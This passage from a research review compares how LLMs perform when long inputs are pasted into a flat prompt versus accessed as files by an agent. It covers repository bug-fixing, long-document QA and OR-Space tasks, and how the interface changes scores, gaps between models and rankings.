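10 tables × 1,000 rows × 10 tokens = 100,000 tokens

10 tables × 100,000 rows × 10 tokens = 10,000,000 tokens

The first set fits in either window, but the second is nearly ten times the size of the larger one. Source code can be bigger still. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) puts the Linux kernel at about 300 million tokens, which would fill GPT 5.6 Sol's window 286 times. A flat prompt has to leave out most of a workspace that large.

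### What length costs when everything fits

Long prompts can lower accuracy well before they reach the model's context limit. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes tests of five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the inputs grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell by a similar amount when the evidence came immediately before the question. Length itself therefore seems to cause some of the loss with a flat prompt, in addition to any difficulty the model has in picking out the evidence without a search tool.

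Long prompts also cost more to run. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with a 16,000-token one. An agent with files doesn't automatically avoid this, because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every turn. But providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. For the two commercial models Belcak and colleagues tested, the charge was a tenth of the normal input price.

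### Whole repositories in the prompt

Bug fixing on SWE-bench has become the main test of very long flat prompts. In May 2025, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues asked in *Putting It All into Context* whether agents need to explore a repository at all when all its files are available from the start. They put the code into a single prompt and had the model restate the relevant parts, reason step by step and write the fix.

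Even with Gemini-1.5-Pro's limit of 2 million tokens, the full repository fitted in the prompt for only 21.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Jiang and colleagues raised this to 85.0% by removing tests, comments and documentation. For the rest, they had a model rank the files by relevance, using only the bug report and the directory tree, and added files in that order until the prompt was full. This kept the files that needed changing in 98.8% of cases. The largest prompts were therefore not completely flat, since a model had already done some of the file discovery.

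The paper compares this method with two others. Agentless is a fixed pipeline that locates the faulty code, repairs it and tests the result. CodeAct is an agent that explores the repository and runs code, so it more closely matches a file-system interface.

| Model | Repository in prompt | Agentless | CodeAct | Interface effect (CodeAct − prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 38.0% | 32.0% | 18.8% | −19.2 |
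| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50.8% | 47.8% | 46.4% | −4.4 |

These results favour the flat prompt, even against an agent that could run code. But the larger gap is probably inflated, because Jiang and colleagues fixed errors in how Agentless parsed Gemini-1.5-Pro's output and did no comparable tuning for CodeAct. Before the fix, Agentless scored only 11.0% with that model. The smaller gap is about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the scores as separate samples.

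Jiang and colleagues describe their flat-prompt method as free of scaffolding and tools, but the harness sampled eight patches for each bug, ran tests on them and chose one by majority vote. Without this selection, Gemini-1.5-Pro solved 32% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The prompts also cost more, averaging $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

Some smaller experiments suggest that the prompt's length hurt the model's performance. Removing comments and documentation raised the score from 27% to 32%. With prompts of a million tokens, the model solved 32% of tasks when the files to be changed came first, 26% when they came last and 28% when their position was random. These differences are all in the expected direction, but with only 100 tasks, each of them could be due to chance.

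Even in 2025, the flat prompt didn't beat the best agents. CodeAct scored 58.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose context window was too small for a flat prompt. Since then, Belcak and colleagues have reported 84.4% for GPT 5.6 Sol in a simple agent that uses only terminal commands. Its context peaked at 18,000 tokens in the median run, while the code in Jiang and colleagues' repositories averaged about 1.4 million tokens without comments. This shows how little of a repository a strong agent needs to read, but not how GPT 5.6 Sol would do with the whole repository in its prompt.

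### Why a later study found the opposite

Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, reached a much more negative conclusion about flat prompts. They built 64,000-token prompts for 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks and included every file that each fix had to change. GPT-5-nano solved none of the tasks, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 7%.

With files and a terminal, GPT-5-nano solved 31% of the same tasks, an interface effect of +31 points, which is far too large to be chance. However, GPT-5-nano is the only model Raju and colleagues tested both ways. The other two agents, with DeepSeek-R1-0528 (30.3%) and Qwen3-32B (15.2%), have no flat-prompt scores. The agents' conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the failed ones tended to be longer. Raju and colleagues point out that harder bugs could explain this just as well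 as longer contexts.

Length can't explain why the two papers disagree, because the prompts that worked better were many times longer. The experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Raju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Up to about 2 million tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| Code in the prompt | As much of the repository as fits | Code ranked by word search, plus every file to be changed |
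| Models with flat prompts | Large Gemini models | GPT-5-nano and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model |
| Form of the fix | Old code and its replacement | Patch with line numbers |
| Choice of patch | Best of eight, using tests and a vote | Single attempt |

The format in which a model must submit its fix probably matters a lot. Raju and colleagues found patches with wrong line numbers and patches for files that didn't exist. A model can understand a bug and still fail this way, because it has to count lines in a long text and gets no error message when it miscounts. An agent can edit the file directly and use ordinary software to produce the patch.

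The score also depends on the model and its instructions. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step from their method, Gemini-1.5-Pro's score fell from 32% to 9%. Smaller or weaker models also did worse with the repository in the prompt. Gemini-Flash-2.0 solved 24% and Minimax-Text-001 solved 15%.

Raju and colleagues' experiment has no short-prompt condition, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that long single prompts exceed what current models can reason over. GPT-5-nano might also have produced malformed patches from a 5,000-token prompt.

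When a repository doesn't fit, the harness can also compress it, but this creates problems for editing. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) compares ways of cutting code down for bug fixing. Many editing tools require the model to quote the exact text it wants to replace, and some compression methods alter that text. In one example, the model rewrote a line that didn't exist in the file. Selecting whole files avoids this. An agent that can reopen the original may recover, but only if it notices that the text in its prompt differs from the original.

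### Moving long inputs into files

A cleaner way to measure the cost of length is to keep the harness and move only the material. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, did this with two coding agents, OpenCode and Claude Code. The agent got the material either in its first prompt or in a file. Each cell gives the score in the prompt, then the score in a file:

| Agent and model | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Questions about 1,000 web documents (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) |
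|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 18 → 64 | 0 → 94 | 32 → 52 |
| OpenCode, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 12 → 40 | 0 → 58 | 36 → 24 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.1 | 12 → 62 | 0 → 84 | 40 → 48 |

The first two columns mainly show what happens when inputs exceed the context limit. None of these models could accept 6 million tokens, and some of the code questions were too long as well. OOLONG is more informative because its inputs fit. It asks for totals over a long list of entries, such as how many belong to a certain category, so the model has to classify nearly every line, and a keyword search helps little. Files raised two scores and lowered the third, and with 50 tasks only GPT-5's gain reaches twice its standard error.

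Belcak and colleagues ran a larger comparison with newer models. They either pasted the long documents into the prompt or saved them as text files, which the agent could search and read in small portions. In most tests, the agent's context could not exceed 16,000 tokens. When it neared this limit, the model wrote itself a short brief and continued in a new conversation, but it rarely needed to do this more than once.

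| Benchmark | Input length in tokens | Claude Opus 4.5, pasted → files | Effect | GPT 5.6 Sol, pasted → files | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting-Stars | 4,000–128,000 | 98.5 → 99.7 | +1.2 | 99.3 → 99.7 | +0.4 |
| AA-LCR | about 100,000 | 65.0 → 84.0 | +19.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 | +1.0 |
| LOONG | about 170,000 | 70.1 → 79.3 | +9.2 | 79.3 → 82.7 | +3.4 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 16,000–500,000 | 60.0 → 100.0 | +40.0 | 80.0 → 100.0 | +20.0 |
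| BABILong | 64,000–1 million | 67.1 → 92.0 | +24.9 | 70.7 → 94.0 | +23.3 |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 | 62.5 → 95.7 | +33.2 | 65.5 → 96.4 | +30.9 |

(The length for LOONG follows from the total number of tokens. Counting-Stars and RULER scores are the average share of items that the model recovered. On Counting-Stars, the share of perfect answers rose by more, 16.1 points for Claude and 4.6 for GPT.)

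Using files never lowered a score here, and it helped most on the longest inputs. It was also cheaper. At list prices, running the LOONG questions with Claude cost $502.10 with files and $1,367.50 with the input pasted into the prompt.

But the pasted prompts were a weak baseline. RULER's documents are longer than Claude Opus 4.5's window, so the model can't have received them whole in one call. They do fit in GPT 5.6 Sol's window, which makes its 65.5% surprising. Sandlund gave the older GPT-5.4 whole RULER documents of 320,000 tokens, and it scored 95.4%. Something other than length probably lowered GPT 5.6 Sol's score.

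The models also wrote far less when the documents were in the prompt. On LOONG, Claude produced about 200 tokens per question with the documents in the prompt and about 4,000 with files. Some of Claude's gain with files may come from reasoning at greater length, which is also possible with a flat prompt.

The seventh benchmark, LongBench v2, shows almost no effect, with a change of −0.4 points for Claude and +1.8 for GPT. Its "pasted" baseline used large amounts of cached text and only about 35,000 new tokens per question with Claude. That looks more like an agent working through files over many turns than a single long prompt, so the comparison may be weak evidence about the effect of pasting.

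Reading from outside the prompt is also a skill that models can lack. Sandlund's harness has only two tools, one for reading a stretch of a document and one for handing a subtask to a fresh copy of the model. Untrained models used it badly, sometimes reading the entire document into one context anyway. Sandlund then trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to work with at most 8,000 tokens at a time. The baseline was GPT-5.4 with the whole document in its prompt. These are their OOLONG scores:

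| Document length in tokens | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole document | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Trained Qwen, 8,000 tokens at a time | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 beyond 40,000 tokens. That is roughly right, though the small model trails by 9 points at 160,000. The scores are noisy, with 30 questions per length, and the table doesn't measure the interface effect because the two rows also use different models. On RULER, which mostly tests finding facts, GPT-5.4 showed no decline up to 320,000 tokens, while the trained model fell from 94.9 to 85.8.

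*PEEK* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a compromise that keeps the material outside the prompt and a map of it, about 1,000 tokens long, inside. The map records what the collection contains, how it is organized and which values have been useful. The system updates it after the agent answers a question, which helps with later questions about the same collection. On one part of OOLONG, the map raised GPT-5-mini's score from 30.3 to 58.1 in one agent and from 32.0 to 76.0 in Codex. These gains suggest that agents lose a lot of accuracy when they have to explore the collection from scratch for every question. The main comparisons have no direct-prompt baseline, so they can't show whether pasting the material into the prompt would have worked better.

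### Does the size of the workspace decide?

These findings suggest a hypothesis: flattening helps while the material is small and complete, and hurts once length costs more than searching. As bookkeeping,

interface effect = cost of a long prompt + gain from running code − cost of finding and using files

The first term, the loss from prompt length, should grow with the workspace. But the third, the loss from searching, also grows, as the failed searches in data lakes show. The hypothesis therefore holds only if the first term grows faster, which isn't guaranteed.

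OR-Space fits the hypothesis, since its workspaces are small and flattening them raised the scores on code. The mobility study's data was also modest in size, but its prompts left most of it out, and results were better with files. Files are trivially better when the material exceeds the context window. GPT 5.6 Sol's results fit well, with effects of 0 to 3 points on the three benchmarks with shorter inputs and 20 to 31 on the others, although the weak baseline may account for some of this.

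The repository studies don't fit this pattern well. Jiang and colleagues' very long prompts still beat an agent, while Raju and colleagues' prompts were a small fraction of that length and failed almost completely. In these cases, size evidently matters less than the model, the instructions and the form of the answer. McMillan's results don't fit well either, because a 6,000-token schema should favour the prompt, but the frontier labs' models did slightly better with files.

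*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the hypothesis. It compares plain prompts with Zhang and colleagues' method, which stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to inspect the text and can call another model on selected pieces. The inputs ranged from about a thousand tokens to several million. As the hypothesis predicts, the method often did worse than the plain prompt below 131,000 tokens, and its gains came on longer inputs.

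The length at which the method starts to beat a plain prompt is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues found that their method beat plain GPT-5 consistently beyond about 16,000 tokens. The two papers used partly different tasks, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that the method helped more with questions about code and structured data than with documents and dialogues, where the model has to understand the text as a whole. When they had the model make eight attempts and chose among them by its own signs of confidence, the method also beat the plain prompt at short lengths, but the plain prompt got only one attempt.

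Neither paper varies size alone in all its tests. A longer OOLONG input contains more entries to classify, so the amount of work grows with the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' simplest task avoids this by hiding one fact in increasing amounts of unrelated text, and GPT-5 performed well on it with long prompts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* isolates length more carefully but tests only prompts, and Lu and colleagues added irrelevant documents only for agents that search. Someone could test the hypothesis properly by adding irrelevant files to OR-Space's Build tasks in steps, up to the limit of the context window, and running every model under both interfaces at each step.

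## Why building, revising and explaining respond differently

OR-Space's three tasks all come from the same 100 small problems, so workspace size can't explain why they respond so differently to the interface. Flattening raised the average score by 8 points on Build and 12 on Revise-code, and hardly changed it on Explain. The tasks differ in what the agent has to do with the files and in how Zhou and colleagues score the result.

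### What flattening removes from each task

| Task | Work that a flat prompt removes | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Listing and opening the request and the tables | Matching the request to the right columns and units, formulating the problem, writing a script with exact names |
| Revise-code | Opening documents, tables and code, possibly in two versions | Everything that remains in Build, plus deciding which parts of the old program still apply |
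| Explain | Opening documents, tables, code and solver records in two versions | Picking out the relevant facts, connecting them and writing the answer |

In the published layout, a Revise task has one folder for the original workspace and another for the revised one, each with its own documents, data and code. An agent that opens the wrong copy of a table gets plausible but outdated numbers, and nothing crashes. A flat prompt shows both copies under their paths, although a model can still mix them up. (One of the evaluation prompts describes a simpler layout with the revised data already in place, so it isn't clear how often agents faced this problem.)

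Explain is the only task that doesn't end in a program. A slightly wrong column name crashes a script, but in a written answer it may lower the score by a few points or not at all.

### Old code as help and hindrance

Most of the bakery's old program is still useful under the new cleaning rule. It already opens the right tables and converts the oven's 8 hours into minutes. The agent has to keep those parts and add the new rule. If it keeps too much, the program prints the old answer and fails. Revision therefore requires the agent both to find its way around the workspace and to separate the reusable logic from the rest. Flattening directly helps only with the navigation.

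In the main experiment, 16 of the 20 models scored higher on Revise-code than on Build. `claude-sonnet-4.5` gained the most, rising from 53% to 78%. `gemini-3-flash` fell from 68% to 45%, and `qwen3-32b` fell by 12 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that strong models use the old program to work out which decisions to represent, how to link the tables and how to number the time periods, whereas other models copy details they should have left out. The length of the extra material is unlikely to be the main problem, because their figures for the gain per thousand added tokens imply only about 1,700 to 2,200 more tokens for the four models they report.

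The large loss for `gemini-3-flash` occurred only with Gurobi. With each of the other three solvers, it gained 13 to 21 points from Build to Revise-code. Something about the combination of old code and Gurobi therefore seems to have caused the loss, rather than a general inability to work with old programs. `claude-sonnet-4.5` gained 13 to 26 points across all four solvers.

The error counts do show some harmful copying. Agents often copied imports such as `scipy` from the old program, or reused its variable names without defining them. Together, missing-module and undefined-name errors rose from about 12 of 2,000 submissions in Build to 100 in Revise. But the models failed 852 Revise-code tasks, so even if the old code caused all 100 errors, most failures had other causes.

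Zhou and colleagues also varied what the agent saw of the old solution. It got the old program, the formal mathematics behind it, or both. These are the average pass rates across all 20 models:

| Solver | Old program | Formal mathematics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 57.4% | 59.0% | 64.8% |
| COPT | 49.1% | 46.6% | 52.4% |
| PuLP/CBC | 59.0% | 53.5% | 62.1% |
| HiGHS | 52.1% | 50.6% | 48.6% |

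Adding the mathematical formulation to the program raised the average score with three solvers and lowered it with HiGHS. With Gurobi, the stronger models gained 10.0 points and the weaker ones 4.8. `gemini-2.5-pro` rose from 69% to 89%, while `qwen3.5-27b` fell from 48% to 40%. A formal statement of the original problem shows what each part of the program is for, which should make it easier to see what the new rules change. The extra material therefore often helped, provided the model could use it.

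All of these comparisons use files and change the content of the workspace or the task, so none of them tests the effect of the interface. The gain from Build to Revise-code can't be attributed to the old program alone either, because the problem changes too, and OR-Space has no condition in which the agent gets the revised problem without any part of the old solution. The comparisons only suggest why files might lower scores more in revision than in building. In revision, an agent has to compare the old program with the new rules and tables, which may be easier when everything is in one prompt. The results for the six models tested under both interfaces are consistent with this explanation. On average, they scored higher on Revise-code than on Build, by 13.3 points with files and 17.3 points with flat prompts.

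But the four-point difference between those gains could be chance. Files hurt four of the six models more on Revise-code than on Build, but hurt `claude-sonnet-4.5` and `gpt-4o` more on Build. The standard error of the average difference, calculated from the spread among the six models, is about 2.9 points. The contrast is larger as a share of failures, since flattening removed 18% of the failures on Build and 37% on Revise-code. These results justify looking for something special about revision, but they don't establish that its penalty is larger.

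### Why the interface hardly mattered for Explain

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that the agent must reconcile evidence from documents, data, code and solver records under either interface. Flattening the files into one prompt removes the directories but not this work. The clearer organization of separate files may also make up for the effort of opening them.

Build and Revise also require the agent to combine evidence from several files, and Zhou and colleagues compare the cross-file reasoning in Explain to that in Revise. Flattening helped considerably in Revise, so the need to reconcile evidence can't by itself explain why Explain didn't benefit. It seems more likely that Explain didn't benefit because the agent has no program to write, and so doesn't need working file paths or exact names in code.

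The scoring rule offers a rival explanation. A script passes or fails, while an Explain answer can earn partial credit, some of it from a model acting as judge. Suppose working with files causes one small slip in 12% of tasks:

average loss = share of tasks with a slip × points lost per slip

If the slip breaks a script that would otherwise have passed, the average loss is 0.12 × 100 = 12 points. If it only leaves out one of seven required facts in an explanation, worth 5 points each, the average loss is 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 points. An effect that small would be hard to notice among the differences of −2.5 to +1.9 points that the six models showed on Explain. If the missing fact also ruined the reasoning, worth another 35 points, the average loss would be 0.12 × 40 = 4.8 points, which would be much easier to notice.

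Explain scores in the main experiment ranged from 13.79 to 86.52, so the rubric can register large differences. `deepseek-v4-flash` scored 77.77 in the Gurobi runs and only 22 to 24 with the other solvers. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the gap, but it shows that the score can fall sharply when something goes badly wrong. Agents with files therefore probably weren't missing whole documents very often, though the scores are much weaker evidence about small slips.

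Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, show how much a pass mark can change a comparison. They tested four models on the same 720 questions about software projects with two search agents. One agent searched an index of code passages by meaning, while the other sent a helper agent to explore the files with terminal-style commands. A judge model scored every answer out of 100. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average score was 30.9 points higher with the index, but the share of answers scoring at least 70 was 49.6 percentage points higher. Raising the pass mark from 50 to 90 widened the gap in the share of passing answers from 27.8 to 63.1 percentage points.

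A pass mark doesn't always enlarge a difference. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 8.0 points in average score and 5.6 in pass rate. The index also did better for every model at every pass mark tested, so the scoring rule changed only the size of its advantage. Zhou and colleagues' solver check is stricter than any of these pass marks, since one wrong name can give a nearly perfect script a zero. Partial credit could therefore hide much of a file penalty on Explain. Reporting the points for required facts separately under each interface would help show whether it does, but the OR-Space paper gives only total scores.

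*Agentic Repository Mining* (Härtel, 2026) compared models given prepared context in a single prompt with agents that could explore the repository using shell commands. It tested them on four labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a changed line helps fix a bug or whether a review comment discusses a security defect. Neither approach was clearly more accurate, even though each label was either right or wrong, with no partial credit. This makes it more plausible that the interface matters less when the agent doesn't have to write a program. But the agents also had access to more information, and Härtel found ambiguous task definitions and questionable labels among the cases where models disagreed with the reference answers, either of which could have obscured an effect.

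Zhou and colleagues also point out that Explain scores correlate only weakly with Build (0.16) and Revise (0.28) scores, whereas Build and Revise scores correlate at 0.82. They conclude that Explain measures something different. This conclusion depends heavily on two models, `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-2.5-flash`, which did reasonably well on code and very badly on explanations. Without them, Explain's correlations with Build and Revise rise to 0.34 and 0.65. Weak correlations also wouldn't show whether the tasks test different skills or are scored differently.

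### Questions about long documents

The near-zero effect on Explain doesn't hold for written answers in general. In *DocFS*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found clear differences when models answered questions about long PDF documents. (This is not the Zhang group that wrote *Recursive Language Models*.) The *DocFS* system turns a document into a directory whose folders follow its sections. Text, tables and images become separate files, with index files to guide the agent and written descriptions that make the images searchable. The agent can read files, search their contents, list directories and match file names.

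They tested two models on MMLongBench-Doc, which covers many kinds of documents, and FinRAGBench-V, which covers financial reports. They then removed parts of the system one at a time. Scores are percentages:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-Plus, MMLongBench-Doc | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, MMLongBench-Doc | Qwen3.5-Plus, FinRAGBench-V | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, FinRAGBench-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 71.6 | 69.7 | 82.3 | 82.3 |
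| No keyword search | 62.0 | 56.6 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| No directory listing | 66.6 | 58.9 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| No correction of the extracted text | 66.7 | 58.7 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| No file system | 66.6 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 71.9 |

The complete system beat the version without files by 3.5 to 10.4 points. But in three of the four columns, an agent with files and no keyword search did worse than a model with no file system. Separate files helped with these questions only when the agent also had a good way to find the relevant passage.

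The version without files also lost the corrected section headings, tables and equations, the index files, and the image descriptions. Comparing it with the file system built from uncorrected text is somewhat fairer, although that file system still had the index files and image descriptions. In this comparison, the effect of files is +0.1 and −5.7 points on MMLongBench-Doc, and +1.8 and +9.7 on FinRAGBench-V. The two large effects, both for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, are well outside sampling error but have opposite signs.

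Zhang and colleagues also report a baseline closer to a full flat prompt, in which the model gets page images and extracted text directly. The complete system scored 5.0 to 7.3 points higher. The documents average 48 pages on one benchmark and 76 on the other, so some of that advantage may come from avoiding a long prompt. The interface affected scores on both FinRAGBench-V, which uses a model judge, and MMLongBench-Doc, which uses fixed rules, so using a judge doesn't necessarily hide a difference.

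### Questions about code repositories

Questions about software projects are closer to Explain, because the answer is usually a free-form account of how or why the code works. Many repositories are too large for a full flat prompt, which is why *JET* (2026) relies on agents with tools, though *CoReQA* (2025) puts a repository's entire contents into the prompt for long-context models. Other studies often use "direct" to mean a prompt with no repository code, which is a task-only prompt.

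*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that didn't include the code with an agent that could search and read the repository. The benchmark has 260 questions about 26 less familiar projects, and a judge gives each answer up to 10 points on each of five qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5's total score rose from 27.69 to 40.67 out of 50 with the agent. Correctness rose from 3.34 to 7.34 and completeness from 2.74 to 7.36, but relevance only rose from 8.65 to 8.88. A model that hasn't seen the code can still write a relevant and readable answer, and the points for those qualities make the total less sensitive to missing facts.

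The total can also change little when one of its parts changes more. With Llama-3.3-70B, using the agent raised correctness by 0.5 points and lowered clarity by 1.3, while the total fell by 0.6. Something similar could have happened on Explain, although only 10 of the 100 points in its rubric are for a clear and direct answer.

The large gains come partly from how the benchmark's questions were selected. Lyu and colleagues wanted to test exploration, so they removed questions that strong models could answer well without the repository. They note that on earlier benchmarks, access to the repository often made only a marginal difference.

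Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-QA*, offer a more useful comparison because they also tested prompts with relevant code. They used 720 questions about 15 Python projects. In one condition, a search system selected passages from the repository and pasted them into the prompt. In another, the model worked as an agent in OpenHands, an open-source harness. A judge scored the answers out of 100:

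| Model | No code | Selected passages | OpenHands agent | Agent − no code | Agent − passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 50.80 | 64.86 | 65.88 | +15.1 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54.61 | 65.39 | 68.57 | +14.0 | +3.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.47 | 62.44 | 66.18 | +14.7 | +3.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 56.64 | 60.72 | 70.15 | +13.5 | +9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.71 | 65.68 | 65.63 | +10.9 | −0.1 |
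| GPT-5.1 | 61.41 | 66.79 | 70.79 | +9.4 | +4.0 |
| **Average** | **54.9** | **64.3** | **67.9** | **+12.9** | **+3.6** |

Most of the agent's advantage disappears once the prompt contains relevant code. With another harness, SWE-agent, the six models scored on average only 1.0 point higher than they did when prompted with selected passages, and three of them scored lower. The reference answers may slightly favor the prompts with selected passages, because Peng and colleagues drafted those answers with a similar retrieval method before experts revised them.

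This pattern is compatible with the result for Explain. The difference between interfaces can be small when both supply much the same evidence and the task ends in a written answer. It is not small for GLM-4.6, however, and a prompt with selected passages still contains much less than the full repository. Explanation is clearly sensitive to the interface when the prompt leaves out the evidence or the agent has poor search tools.

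## Effects on score levels, gaps between models and rankings

People often use benchmark scores to choose between models. If a file-system interface lowers every model's score by ten points, the benchmark becomes harder but the choice stays the same. The choice may change if the interface lowers one model's score by twenty points and leaves another's unchanged. An interface can therefore affect the general level of scores, the gaps between models and their ranking, but an average interface effect describes only the change in level.

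### Level, gap and order

Suppose two models have these invented scores:

| | Flat prompt | Files | Interface effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Model B | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Gap (A − B) | 20 | 30 | +10 |

The average effect is −10 points, but files hurt model B more. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and interface:

interaction = effect for A − effect for B = gap with files − gap with flat prompt

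Here the interaction is −5 − (−15) = +10 points. Other scores could give the same average effect with a different interaction. If both models lost 10 points, the interaction would be zero and only the level would change. If A fell to 55 while B rose to 65, the interaction would be −30 and B would overtake A.

The order changes only when the interaction favors the lower-scoring model and is larger than the original gap. This can easily happen between closely matched models, even by chance. An interaction combines four scores, so it is noisier than an interface effect. With 100 tasks and scores near 50%, its standard error is √(4 × 5²) = 10 points, if we treat the scores as independent samples.

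The published comparisons show very different patterns. "Spread" here means the highest score minus the lowest:

| Comparison | Models | Average effect | Spread with prompt | Spread with files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Space Build, full flat prompt | 6 | −8.2 | 28 | 47 |
| OR-Space Revise-code, full flat prompt | 6 | −12.2 | 44 | 45 |
| OR-Space Explain, full flat prompt | 6 | +0.3 | 28.6 | 27.2 |
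| Mobility study, task-only prompt (4-bit Qwen models of 4B and above) | 7 | +41.5 | 60 | 21.3 |
| McMillan's database questions, schema in prompt | 10 | −2.5 | 19.4 | 36.2 |

### A wider spread in the same order

On Build, the six models that Zhou and colleagues tested finished in the same order under both interfaces. From first to last, they scored 0, 3, 7, 9, 11 and 19 points lower with files than with a flat prompt, so every gap between neighbours grew. If the losses were unrelated to rank, they would increase in this order only once in 720 times. Noise in the flat-prompt scores would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a lucky score raises a model's rank and makes its loss look bigger.

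The likely explanation is that weaker models make more mistakes when handling files. `gpt-4o` lost 43% of its successes, while `gemini-3.1-pro` lost none overall. If every model had lost the same proportion, say a tenth, the spread would have shrunk from 28 points to about 25.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The extra 19 points are only about twice their standard error, and they come from the two most extreme models. Without `gpt-4o`, the spread grows from 12 to 23 points, an increase barely larger than its standard error. The increase also depends on the solver. When Zhou and colleagues reran the file condition with HiGHS instead of Gurobi, the spread among these six models was 29 points, almost the same as with the flat prompt, while with COPT it was 52 points.

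The stable order is also partly luck, since several models ranked next to each other were only two to four points apart with the flat prompt. `deepseek-v4-pro` fell from second to fifth of six when the solver was changed to COPT, although the agents still worked with files. On this task, changing the solver reordered the models more than changing the interface did.

Revise-code comes closest to a change in score level alone. Every model lost between 7 and 15 points, the spread grew by one point, and the ranking changed only in that two models that had tied were no longer tied with files. Yet `gpt-4o` again lost a larger proportion of its successes than `gemini-3.1-pro`, 28% against 14%. Whether the interface affected weaker models more therefore depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a proportion of each model's successes.

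### A narrower spread near the ceiling

In the mobility study, files instead narrowed the gaps between models. Among the 4-bit Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters, scores ranged from 12.0% to 72.0% with the task-only prompt and from 77.3% to 98.7% with files. The narrowing came with access to the workspace, which let the smaller models fix programs that would otherwise have crashed. The schema summary slightly widened the spread, from 60 points to 65.

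The gap in pass rates also shrank because pass rates cannot exceed 100%. A model that already passes 72% of its attempts can gain at most 28 points, while one that passes 12% can gain 88. But the relative difference in failures grew. With the task-only prompt, Qwen 3.5 4B failed 66 of 75 attempts and Qwen 3.5 27B failed 28, so the smaller model failed about 2.4 times as often. With files, they failed 17 and 1, so the smaller model failed 17 times as often.

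With files, the tasks were nearly too easy for the larger models. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that on 11 of the 15 tasks, the six 4-bit Qwen models from 9B upward passed at least 29 of their 30 combined attempts. Qwen 3.6 27B ranked first with the task-only prompt and third with files, but this drop means little because with files it passed only two fewer attempts than the leader. The researchers found no reliable difference between any two of the four highest-scoring Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models.

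The narrowing also disappears if we include Qwen 3.5 2B, and the spread instead grows from 68 to 88 points. This model gained little from files and accounted for 67 of the 115 failures with files among the eight 4-bit Qwen models. Files brought the other models' scores closer together because even the 4B model could use the tools well enough to benefit.

### Changes in order

In McMillan's comparison, only one of the ten models, `gemini-2.5-flash`, kept its rank when the database schema moved from the prompt into files. `gpt-5-mini` rose from ninth to third, `llama-4-maverick` fell from fifth to ninth, and `qwen3-32b` fell from eighth to last.

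`gpt-5-mini` jumped to third place with files, but the models in third to seventh place scored between 77.1% and 75.0%, and each score has a standard error of about two points. `gpt-5-mini` could easily have finished seventh in a second run.

Some of the changes in the gaps between models are much better supported than the ranks. `gpt-5-mini` was 5.4 points behind `llama-4-maverick` with the schema in the prompt and 16.2 points ahead with files. This change of about 22 points is nearly five times its standard error if all the attempts are independent, and more than twice its standard error if the four file formats always gave identical results.

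That doesn't fully establish a reversal, because `llama-4-maverick`'s lead with the prompt is less than twice its standard error, so the two models may have been equally good in that setting. But someone who saw only the prompt scores could not have predicted how far apart the models would be with files.

The mobility study found a larger reversal. Mistral Small 3.2 led the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B by 17 points with the schema-summary prompt but trailed it by 43 with files. This 60-point change in the gap is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 15 tasks. Mistral's difficulty was at least partly in using tools, since 17 of its 49 failures with files ended in the same tool call failing repeatedly. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to model family, because the models also differ in training, prompt format and recommended settings.

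### Different tools for the same files

These comparisons are all between files and a prompt, but file interfaces also differ from one another. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *SWE-agent*, that these differences matter. They argued that language models need interfaces designed for them, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor, and built commands for searching, viewing and editing code.

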